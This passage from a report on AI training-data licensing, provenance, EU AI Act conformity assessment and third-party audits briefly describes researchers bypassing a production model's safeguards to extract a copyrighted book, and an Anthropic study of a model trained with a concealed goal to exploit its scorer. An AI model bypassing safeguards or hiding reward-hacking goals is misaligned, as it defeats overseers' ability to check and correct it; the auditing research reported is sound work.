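Really Simple Licensing (RSL) goes further by letting a website state a price. Its first full version came out on 10 December 2025. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) considers the specification stable and ready for use, and names Yahoo, Ziff Davis and O'Reilly Media among its contributors. The RSL Collective's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 0.9 Specification* (2025), an earlier draft, lists elements that identify the content, its copyright owner, the permitted and prohibited uses, and the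 payment. The terms can include payment for each crawl or just a credit to the author, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025).

An RSL file is an offer. A company that crawls the pages without paying hasn't signed anything, so whether it has accepted the offer depends on national contract law. TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025) noted at the launch that large publishers backed the scheme but that it would work only if AI companies adopted it. The file can still help a publisher in court as dated evidence that it reserved its rights and had set a price.

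Several protocols are in use, so a developer can claim not to have recognised the one a website chose. Signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to follow robots.txt and other "appropriate" protocols, but which protocols are appropriate is open to dispute. In December 2025 the Commission therefore opened a consultation on a list of generally agreed protocols. Signatories would find it harder to claim that they didn't recognise a listed protocol. A website owner who prefers a newer protocol should check whether the Commission has listed it, and should use robots.txt as well either way.

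### What a crawler log misses

A server log and a dated copy of robots.txt can together prove that a company's crawler fetched a forbidden page, as in the ExampleBot case. The log can't show whether the company then trained a model on the page, used it for search or threw it away.

An empty log proves even less. Suppose an electricians' forum blocks every AI crawler in January 2026 and none of them appears in its log that year. Its posts could still reach a training set in several ways:

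- A member reposts a popular guide on another site, which allows crawling.
- A public archive copied the forum in 2024, before the block, and a developer downloads the archive.
- A contractor collects the posts with software that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.
- A data broker sells a collection that includes them.

A robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it, so it has no effect on copies of a work posted elsewhere. An opt-out inside the work's own file, such as a notice in a photograph's metadata, is copied along with the file. But many websites remove metadata from uploaded pictures, and plain text that is copied and pasted has none.

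### Following a licence chain

A developer who downloads a ready-made dataset inherits every mistake in its chain of licences. Suppose a university group compiles 100,000 texts for a chatbot that gives careers advice. It publishes the collection under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that permits any use if the user credits the author. The texts came from three places:

| Source | Texts | Label at the source |
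|---|---|---|
| Government career guides | 60,000 | CC BY (attribution only) |
| Course notes from private colleges | 30,000 | CC BY-NC (attribution, no commercial use) |
| Forum posts | 10,000 | None |

A company wants to train a paid chatbot on the collection. It should go through the chain as follows:

1. **The label on the collection** covers only rights that the university group holds, such as any rights in the selection and arrangement. The group can't give away the colleges' rights.
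2. **The career guides** are fine to use with credit. The company has to keep the authors' names, which is easy to get wrong if someone deleted that column to save space.
3. **The course notes** carry no permission for a commercial chatbot. The company needs a new licence from the colleges or a legal exception, such as the EU's exception for text and data mining.
4. **The forum posts** have no licence. A missing label doesn't mean that the authors gave up their rights, so again the company needs permission or an exception.

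The company can use 60,000 of the 100,000 texts if it relies on licences alone, although the label on the collection seemed to cover all of them. It can remove the others only if each text still has a note of its source. If the group had merged the texts into one file, or used a language model to rewrite them in a uniform style, the company might have to discard everything. It should also save a dated copy of each licence page, because websites change their terms. A Creative Commons licence can't be revoked for someone who already has the work, but that person may need to prove which licence applied when they got it.

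Real datasets have many more than three sources. If a dataset draws on 50, and each licence record independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average, two or three would be wrong. For a 95% chance that all 50 are right, each would need about a 99.9% chance of being right.

A spot check can easily miss errors. If three of the 50 records are wrong and an auditor examines ten at random, the auditor will find none of the errors about half the time ((40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.504). Errors in real records are often connected, for instance because one person copied the same label onto 20 sources. That raises the chance that every record is right, but it also means that one mistake can mislabel all 20 sources.

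### How often the labels were wrong

A few years ago, licence labels on public datasets were right far less than 95% of the time. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their original sources. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues reported that popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets. When the sites did give one, it was wrong more than half the time, and often more permissive than the creator had intended. If each label has an even chance of being correct, five labels will all be correct about 3% of the time.

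The group later found the same fault in the sources from which datasets are built. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video* (2024) covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in the widely used ones came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. The careers dataset above is therefore fairly typical. A buyer who reads only the final dataset's licence will usually miss the restriction.

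Meanwhile, website owners were restricting access to their content. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind common training sets. In a single year, robots.txt rules came to block AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Many sites also had terms of service that contradicted their robots.txt file, so even a careful developer could not always tell what the owner wanted.

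These audits cover public datasets from before the newer licensing schemes, so their percentages are historical. Their method is still the right one, because the researchers traced each dataset to its origin instead of trusting the hosting site's label.

### Asking the model itself

An outsider without access to any records can try to infer the training data from the model. *Membership inference* relies on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data slightly better than other text. A tester measures how well the model predicts each word of a passage, and treats an unusually good score as a sign that the passage was in the training data.

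The difference is usually small. Researchers often measure it by the AUC, the chance that a passage from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues used one of the most powerful methods, which compares the model with many others that the tester trains, some with the passage and some without. In realistic conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. Most outsiders would do worse, because they lack both the computing power and a good sample of the provider's data.

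A hypothetical example shows what such weak tests mean for an author. Suppose a provider trained on 200 of 1,000 books, and a test flags 10% of those 200 books and 1% of the other 800.

| | Used in training | Not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 792 | 972 |

A flagged book was in the training data 71% of the time, which may justify questioning the provider but is hardly proof. Negative results are nearly useless, because they lower the chance that a book was in the training data only from 20% to 18.5%.

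The 1% is itself hard to establish, because measuring false alarms requires texts that resemble the author's book in every way but were certainly not in the training data. Testers have often used books published after the model's training ended, but newer books differ in other ways, such as the events they mention. Zhang, Das and colleagues conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that such tests can't support a claim in court, and they recommend planting a random marker instead. A forum owner could make up 1,000 meaningless sentences and publish one at random. A later model that wasn't trained on that sentence would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others. This works only for people who planted a marker before a crawler collected their text.

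Getting a model to reproduce a long passage word for word is much stronger evidence. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing its safeguards. The same approach recovered only 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which refused to continue. The lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI hadn't trained on the book, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it, and a provider can train a model not to recite what it has memorised.

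### The books that Anthropic downloaded

Even perfect extraction would not reveal where Anthropic got its copies, a fact that cost the company $1.5 billion. The three authors who sued it in August 2024 already knew about Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, because Anthropic had acknowledged using a public dataset that included it. Their lawyers learned of much larger sources from internal documents and testimony obtained through the lawsuit. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror.

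Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use under American law, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he ruled that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, and the company had kept some of those copies after deciding not to train on them again. Anthropic settled before trial, and the court gave its final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). The payment comes to about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. The number of works is far smaller than the seven million copies, partly because many were duplicates and partly because the settlement covers only books with a timely US copyright registration.

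A licence template could not have revealed Anthropic's downloads of pirated books, because it covers only data obtained under a licence. Anthropic could have used the best available terms for every dataset it licensed, and made only true declarations, without the pirated books appearing in its licensing records. A missing licence would not have identified the problem either, because the company also had no licence to train on the books it bought and scanned, and Alsup found that use lawful.

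A provenance record for every stored file would have worked better, if the staff had filled it in honestly. Any lawyer who saw "Library Genesis" in the source field would have been alarmed. But employees who know that an entry will cause trouble have a reason to leave it blank, and outsiders would still have needed access to the record. A customer's best protection would have been the right to send in an auditor, who could have compared the company's storage with its receipts and licences and found seven million books without a receipt.

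## Going through self-assessment, audit and certification

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems, sign a declaration and start selling without an outside audit. A smaller group needs approval from a notified body first. Some companies also buy a voluntary certificate, often because a customer asks for one.

### Which route applies

The route depends on the system's purpose and, for biometric uses, on which standards the provider has followed. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43* web page and, for regulated products, on the July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*.

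| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Biometric use, and the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider chooses between internal control (Annex VI) and a notified body (Annex VII) |
| Biometric use, and the standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| Any other Annex III use, such as recruitment or credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) |
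| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The procedure in the product's own law, with parts of Annex VII added |

Emotion recognition is a biometric use, so the provider's route can change as standards appear. Take a company that wants to sell museums a webcam system like the one in the RIOT installation:

- **If the duties applied today**, it would need a notified body. Article 43 asks about standards for the system requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and those standards are still in development. EN 18286 doesn't help, because it covers quality management.
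- **If the Commission cites all the missing standards** and the company applies them in full, it may assess itself.
- **If the company skips part of the accuracy standard**, it needs a notified body again.
- **If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction**, the company needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

Autischer and colleagues called their RIOT exercise a self-certification, but a company selling the same classifier could not yet self-certify it. When that becomes possible, the process may not be much stricter than the exercise. If the accuracy standard lets providers choose their own pass mark, as the draft of EN 18286 does, the company could set the mark at 60% and approve its own classifier with a score of 68%.

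The provider of the application-ranking software does its own assessment, whether or not any standards exist. The Commission can change this by moving recruitment and the other Annex III uses to the notified-body route. It must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the assessments.

Regulated products follow older laws, most of them written without AI in mind. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws' procedures with Annex VII. Its authors work for Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. They found that many of the procedures examine the product without auditing the organisation behind it, so an assessor learns little about how the maker will handle a system whose behaviour changes. The July 2026 amendment closed this gap by adding an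 audit of the quality system.

Jacobs and colleagues describe another gap in the AI Act. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. EU medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices from this assessment, even dangerous ones. Custom-made software that informs a life-or-death diagnosis can therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

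### Internal control

Under *Annex VI*, the provider makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality-management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the system, and the way it will monitor it after release, match the documentation.

The provider then completes the formalities in Articles 47 to 49 of the Act. It signs an *EU declaration of conformity*, which makes it responsible for the claim that the system complies, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the *CE marking*, which manufacturers also put on products such as toys and kettles to declare that the products meet EU law. Software can display the mark digitally, for example on its start screen. For most Annex III uses, the provider also registers itself and the system in the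 EU database.

The CE marking on a CV-ranking tool records the provider's own conclusion that the tool meets the legal requirements, though it can look like an outside body's approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". A buyer who sees no number should assume that nobody outside the company has checked the system.

The provider can do all three checks in Annex VI at a desk. The documentation has to include test reports, but the provider does not have to repeat the tests or ask anyone else to. With the ranking software, the people who overlooked the new electricians' qualification when they built the test set could read their own report, see 93% and sign. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality system. The provider must keep monitoring its product, but no outside body checks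 whether it does.

### Assessment by a notified body

The European Commission's *Annex VII* web page sets out a longer procedure:

1. **Application.** The provider submits its quality-system documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. It declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.
2. **Quality system.** The notified body decides whether the quality system meets Article 17, and gives its reasons.
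3. **Technical file.** The body examines the documentation of the particular system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as it needs them for the task.
4. **Tests.** It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body has to carry out adequate tests itself.
5. **Model.** It can inspect the model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient.
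6. **Decision.** It issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
7. **Surveillance.** The body carries out periodic audits, for which the provider must open the premises where it designs and tests its systems. It may test certified systems again during these audits.

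Access to the data is the most valuable part of this procedure because it could reveal gaps like the missing electricians' qualification. But under current rules, recruitment software goes through internal control, so no notified body will look for that gap.

The rule on model access is weaker. A reluctant provider can dispute whether "all other reasonable means" have been exhausted, since it can nearly always offer one more test. Trade-secret law also limits access.

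The notified body may rely on the provider's tests if it finds them satisfactory, so a certificate under Annex VII does not prove that anyone outside the company ran the system. A buyer should ask for the assessment's conclusions and a list of the tests the body ran itself.

### Finding a notified body

A notified body may assess only the types of system for which a member state has designated it. The July 2026 amendment gives each type a code. The webcam system would need a body with codes AIB 0203, for emotion recognition, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. Agents fall under AIH 0401, the code for emerging AI technologies that the other codes don't cover. *Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and their permitted activities. A provider can use the list to check how many bodies currently hold the codes its system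 needs.

Designation has been slow. *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of reviewers could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. After legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk duties, Team-NB complained that little had been done in almost two years to set up national designation procedures. A country first needs an authority that can designate bodies, and *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Commission's 7 September list of national contacts still showed several member states with no designated authority.

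Two rules ease the shortage. A provider can normally choose a notified body in any member state. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products if their existing designation covers certain requirements on independence and competence. However, they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

For some systems, the provider cannot freely choose who does the assessment. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of a notified body.

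### What the official estimates say about cost

The Commission's main cost estimates come from its 2021 impact assessment, so they concern the draft law, not the final one. They assume that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500.

The verification figure of €7,500 looks low for a thorough assessment. If an assessor charges €1,500 a day, it pays for five days to audit a quality system, read a technical file, examine the data and perhaps run tests.

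A study for the Commission put the cost of a new quality-management system much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A large manufacturer that already has one pays far less. A start-up with a single €170,000 product could spend more on the quality system than on the product, and it needs the system on either route. The cost of a notified body may therefore be a small part of its total cost.

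### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants an outside certificate for its AI management usually chooses ISO/IEC 42001. The certifying bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It adds AI-specific demands, such as auditors who understand AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The audit has two stages:

- **Stage 1** establishes whether the company is ready. Auditors read its policies, risk assessments and list of controls, settle the scope, and check that it has carried out an internal audit and a management review.
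- **Stage 2** establishes whether staff follow the system. Auditors interview people, pick projects and trace each one through the records. For the ranking software, they might ask to see the risk assessment, the decision to release it and the last three complaints.

Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a *nonconformity*. A company has to correct a major one, such as having no risk assessments, before it gets the certificate, but only needs an acceptable plan to correct a minor one, such as a single missing signature. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit and do a fuller audit before renewal.

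The certifier sets the length of the audit in auditor days, based mainly on the number of people whose work is in scope, and adjusts it for complexity. In management-system certification, a surveillance visit commonly takes about a third as long as the first audit, and a renewal about two-thirds. A company whose first audit took 12 auditor days would have two four-day surveillance visits and an eight-day renewal.

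Auditors cannot read everything in that time, so they take samples. For companies with many similar offices, a long-standing rule of the International Accreditation Forum sets the minimum sample at the square root of the number of offices. With 25 offices, auditors visit at least five in the first audit and three at each surveillance visit. If one office ignores the procedures and the auditors choose five at random, they have a one in five chance of visiting it in the first audit.

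A narrow scope can make a certificate even weaker evidence. A company may certify only the department that builds its customer-service chatbot and then print the certificate on a brochure for its hiring software. The scope statement will show that the certificate covers only the chatbot department. A buyer can also ask for the *statement of applicability*, in which the company lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others.

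An audit under ISO/IEC 42006 assesses only the organisation, however well it is done. Jacobs and colleagues explain that accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not make a body competent to assess technical systems. For Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, because the assessor must also judge the technical file.

### What an auditor can find with more access

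The table applies different kinds of access to the ranking software. An auditor may have several of them at once.

| Access to | What the auditor could find | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A risk review that never took place; a test set with no recent applications | A false entry that fits the rest of the file |
| The running system | Low rankings for electricians with the new qualification | Failures on inputs that the auditor doesn't think of trying |
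| Training and test data | That the new qualification never appears; that test applications were also in the training data | How the finished software treats unfamiliar applications |
| Weights | Rare inputs that cause failures; clues on which the ranking depends | Why the team made its choices |
| Staff | That the team ran the test 14 times and reported the best result | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

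*Weights* are a model's parameters. An auditor who has them can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to find inputs that produce worse outputs. An auditor who can only query the model has to find such inputs largely by trial and error. Weights also let an auditor briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether an ability the provider claims to have removed comes back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for these reasons that auditors need weights, along with documents, code and data from development.

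An experiment at Anthropic gives some support to this view. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a concealed goal, which was to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers. Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

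Only one team worked without access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled, so the experiment can't establish how much access matters. It also can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the data, because the successful teams had both and searched the data as well. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether Annex VII is right to offer data early and weights last. That order is probably right for the ranking software, because the fault lies in what is missing from the data. An auditor would have a better case for asking for the weights from the start when a model might conceal an ability.

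More access also creates risks, because a copy of the weights can leak and training data may contain private information. Working remotely or on the company's own computers reduces both risks, but it lets the company see what the auditor tries. An auditor who wants to surprise the company needs it to agree in advance not to watch the tests.

### Levels of assurance for frontier models

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, already invite outsiders to test them, but "independently tested" can mean a week of queries or months of work inside the company. Several proposals try to make clear how much time and access the testers had.

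*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document in which the developer says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ in, among other things, the reviewer's sources and how much the developer publishes. Such a review would catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

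In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors verify developers' claims and judge their practices against outside standards, using secure access to non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as the general starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2, which involves deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

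The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, so even an AAL-3 audit could conclude, with good evidence, that a model is dangerous. The scheme is useful because a reader of an AAL-1 report would know that the auditor had to take some of the company's statements on trust. The top level is still a research goal, because nobody has shown how to rule out deception by a company that controls the computers, the records and the staff the auditor interviews.

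### Certificates for AI agents

Private certificates have appeared faster than official ones. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor checks the company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, produce harmful content or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter.

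This addresses a weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, because someone outside the company runs the product. For the agent that tidies shared files, a buyer would learn more from a record of attempted harmful deletions than from meeting minutes. The buyer still needs to know how many attempts the testers made, how many succeeded, and whether the agent had the tools and permissions the buyer plans to give it. By the rule of three, even after 1,000 independent attempts without a failure, the failure rate on attempts of that kind could still be 0.3%, and a determined attacker will invent other kinds.

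The company behind AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to want honest tests, but a company that sells both certificates and policies also gains from having more customers.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a certificate called STAR for AI. Its basic level is a self-assessment questionnaire about security controls, and its higher level adds ISO/IEC 42001 certification. A buyer can learn from it whether a supplier controls access to its models, but unlike AIUC-1, it does not involve trials of a particular agent. Neither certificate gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

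### New York's bias audits

New York City has required outside audits of hiring software since July 2023, and its experience is the best evidence of how compulsory AI audits work in practice. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an *automated employment decision tool* must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

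The auditor has to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For software that gives scores, the steps are as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and the software scores all 1,000. Half of them, 500 people, score above the median.
2. Of these 500, 330 are men and 170 are women.
3. The *scoring rate* is the share of a group above the median. It is 330/600 = 55% for men and 170/400 = 42.5% for women.
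4. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. For women it is 42.5/55 = 0.77.

A rule of thumb in US federal guidelines treats a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.77 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio counts everyone who applied, suitable or not. Suppose 200 of the men and 100 of the women are suitable, and the software puts 93% of the suitable men and 93% of the suitable women in the top half. The ratio is 0.77, although the software treats suitable men and women alike. If the software moved 40 of those suitable women into the bottom half and replaced them with 40 unsuitable women, it would be much worse for suitable women, but the ratio would still be 0.77. Software that ranked applications at random would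 have a ratio close to 1.

The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and it would not have revealed the problem with the electricians' qualification unless it mainly affected one sex or ethnic group. An employer can sometimes also use other employers' data, so the published ratio may be based on people who applied elsewhere.

Few employers published even this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 13 notices about the use of such tools and 18 audit reports, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

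It's impossible to tell from that figure how many broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read CVs can decide, without telling anyone, that the rules don't cover its software. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged it exempt or is ignoring the law. An employer that receives a bad ratio has an obvious reason to reconsider whether its tool is covered.

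The city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller published a review of its enforcement in December 2025. The agency had received only two complaints about such tools between July 2023 and June 2025. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

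The low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers complied. Applicants can rarely tell that software rejected them, and when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The agency found one violation among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential violations among the same companies. The auditors did not prove those violations, but the difference suggests that the agency's checks were too shallow to support any conclusion about compliance.

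### Choosing between self-assessment and outside review

Self-assessment is cheaper and usually faster. The provider's engineers already know the system and can fix a fault on the day they find it. An outside body first has to learn how the system works, may have a waiting list, and under Annex VII has no deadline for its decision. If notified bodies stay scarce, sending every hiring tool to them could delay improvements as well as bad products.

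But the engineers' knowledge helps only with problems they think to look for, and they have to report bad results to the people who want to sell the product. An outsider can ask a simple question that the team has stopped asking, such as whether the qualifications in the test set are still current. An outsider who sees only documents loses much of that advantage, and one whose fee depends on the provider may not insist on an answer.

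For the ranking software, a full self-assessment combined with a narrow outside test is probably the best value. The provider would prepare the file, and an independent tester would run the software on recent applications chosen by employers, including some with new and foreign qualifications. This would cost less than a complete third-party review and would have had a good chance of finding the fault that affected the electricians. A system that identifies people for the police justifies the complete review, because a mistake can put someone in a cell and the police have little reason to publicise it.

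New York's experience shows that, under both routes, someone has to check which companies claim to be exempt. The AI Act handles this better than Local Law 144. A provider that decides its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and so is not high-risk, must still document its reasons and register the system. The European Union's 2026 amendment shortened the registration entry but kept the duty to register. National authorities can therefore look up which companies exempted themselves and ask each one for its reasons, which New York's inspectors could not do.

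## Judging whether a certifier can be relied on

A company that wants a certificate usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee. This gives the certifier a reason to be lenient, because a client that fails can hire someone else next time. The incentive exists even without bribery, as long as companies know which certifiers ask fewer questions.

Several safeguards discourage lax certification. Accreditation bodies check whether certifiers are competent and impartial, and courts can order a negligent certifier to pay damages. A certifier that approves bad products may lose its reputation and the clients who were paying for it. Authorities can supervise certifiers and withdraw a notified body's designation. Most of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from industries older than AI.

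### Accreditation in practice

Each EU country has one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with the certifiers it checks. Its assessors read a certifier's procedures, check its auditors' qualifications, review a sample of its files and accompany its auditors on a few visits. They return regularly and can suspend the accreditation if they find serious faults. Standards govern this work too, and the European Commission adopted a new decision on them in February 2026.

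Assessors can easily miss a certifier's careless audits because they see only a small sample of its work and because auditors take more care when someone is watching.

Certifiers don't need accreditation to issue voluntary certificates, so any firm may audit a company against ISO/IEC 42001 and issue a certificate. ISO itself does not certify anyone. A buyer should look up the certifier in the accreditation body's public register and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, since some certifiers are accredited only for other standards.

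It is hard to decide how demanding accreditation should be. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a study of other industries by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns of a "race to the bottom" among certifiers and recommends removing those that perform poorly. But it also warns that overly strict requirements could keep out new firms with better ways of testing AI.

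### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures a plant's pollution on three visits and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. They also barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

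Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audit system produced unreliable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system:

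1. **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. **Repeat checks.** Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

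The engineers also checked some plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

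The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one. An accreditation body that vetted these firms for competence would therefore have missed the main problem, which was how plants hired and paid them.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

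Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part helped. The researchers expect the parts to depend on one another. An assigned auditor could still take a side payment from the plant if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor who wasn't assigned would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

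### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A certifier's reputation protects customers only if they find out about its mistakes. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

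The seal did not make these sites worse. Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, explains the result by who applies. A well-known shop hardly needs a seal, but a dubious one gains a lot from looking safe. An invented example shows how this can defeat even a certifier that turns many applicants away:

- Of 10,000 websites, 250 (2.5%) are untrustworthy.
- A tenth of the honest sites apply for the seal, which makes 975. Forty per cent of the untrustworthy ones apply, which makes 100.
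- The certifier approves all the honest applicants and rejects half of the untrustworthy ones.
- Of the 1,025 sites with the seal, 50 are untrustworthy, or 4.9%. Among the sites without it, the figure is 2.2%.

Untrustworthy sites are four times as likely to apply here as trustworthy ones, so the certifier has to reject more than three-quarters of them for the seal to be a good sign. If it rejected exactly three-quarters, a certified site would be just as likely to be untrustworthy as any other site. If it rejected 90%, only 1% of the certified sites would be untrustworthy.

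TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both statements can be true without contradicting the finding, as the example shows. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. SiteAdvisor looked for problems such as unwanted software and junk email, while TRUSTe's rules concerned consent to the use of personal data. But a visitor who saw a seal containing the word "trust" was unlikely to know how narrow its rules were. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

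The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it advertised. TRUSTe settled the case in 2014 for $200,000. Visitors to a certified site could not have noticed a missing recheck, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done it.

### The breast implants filled with industrial silicone

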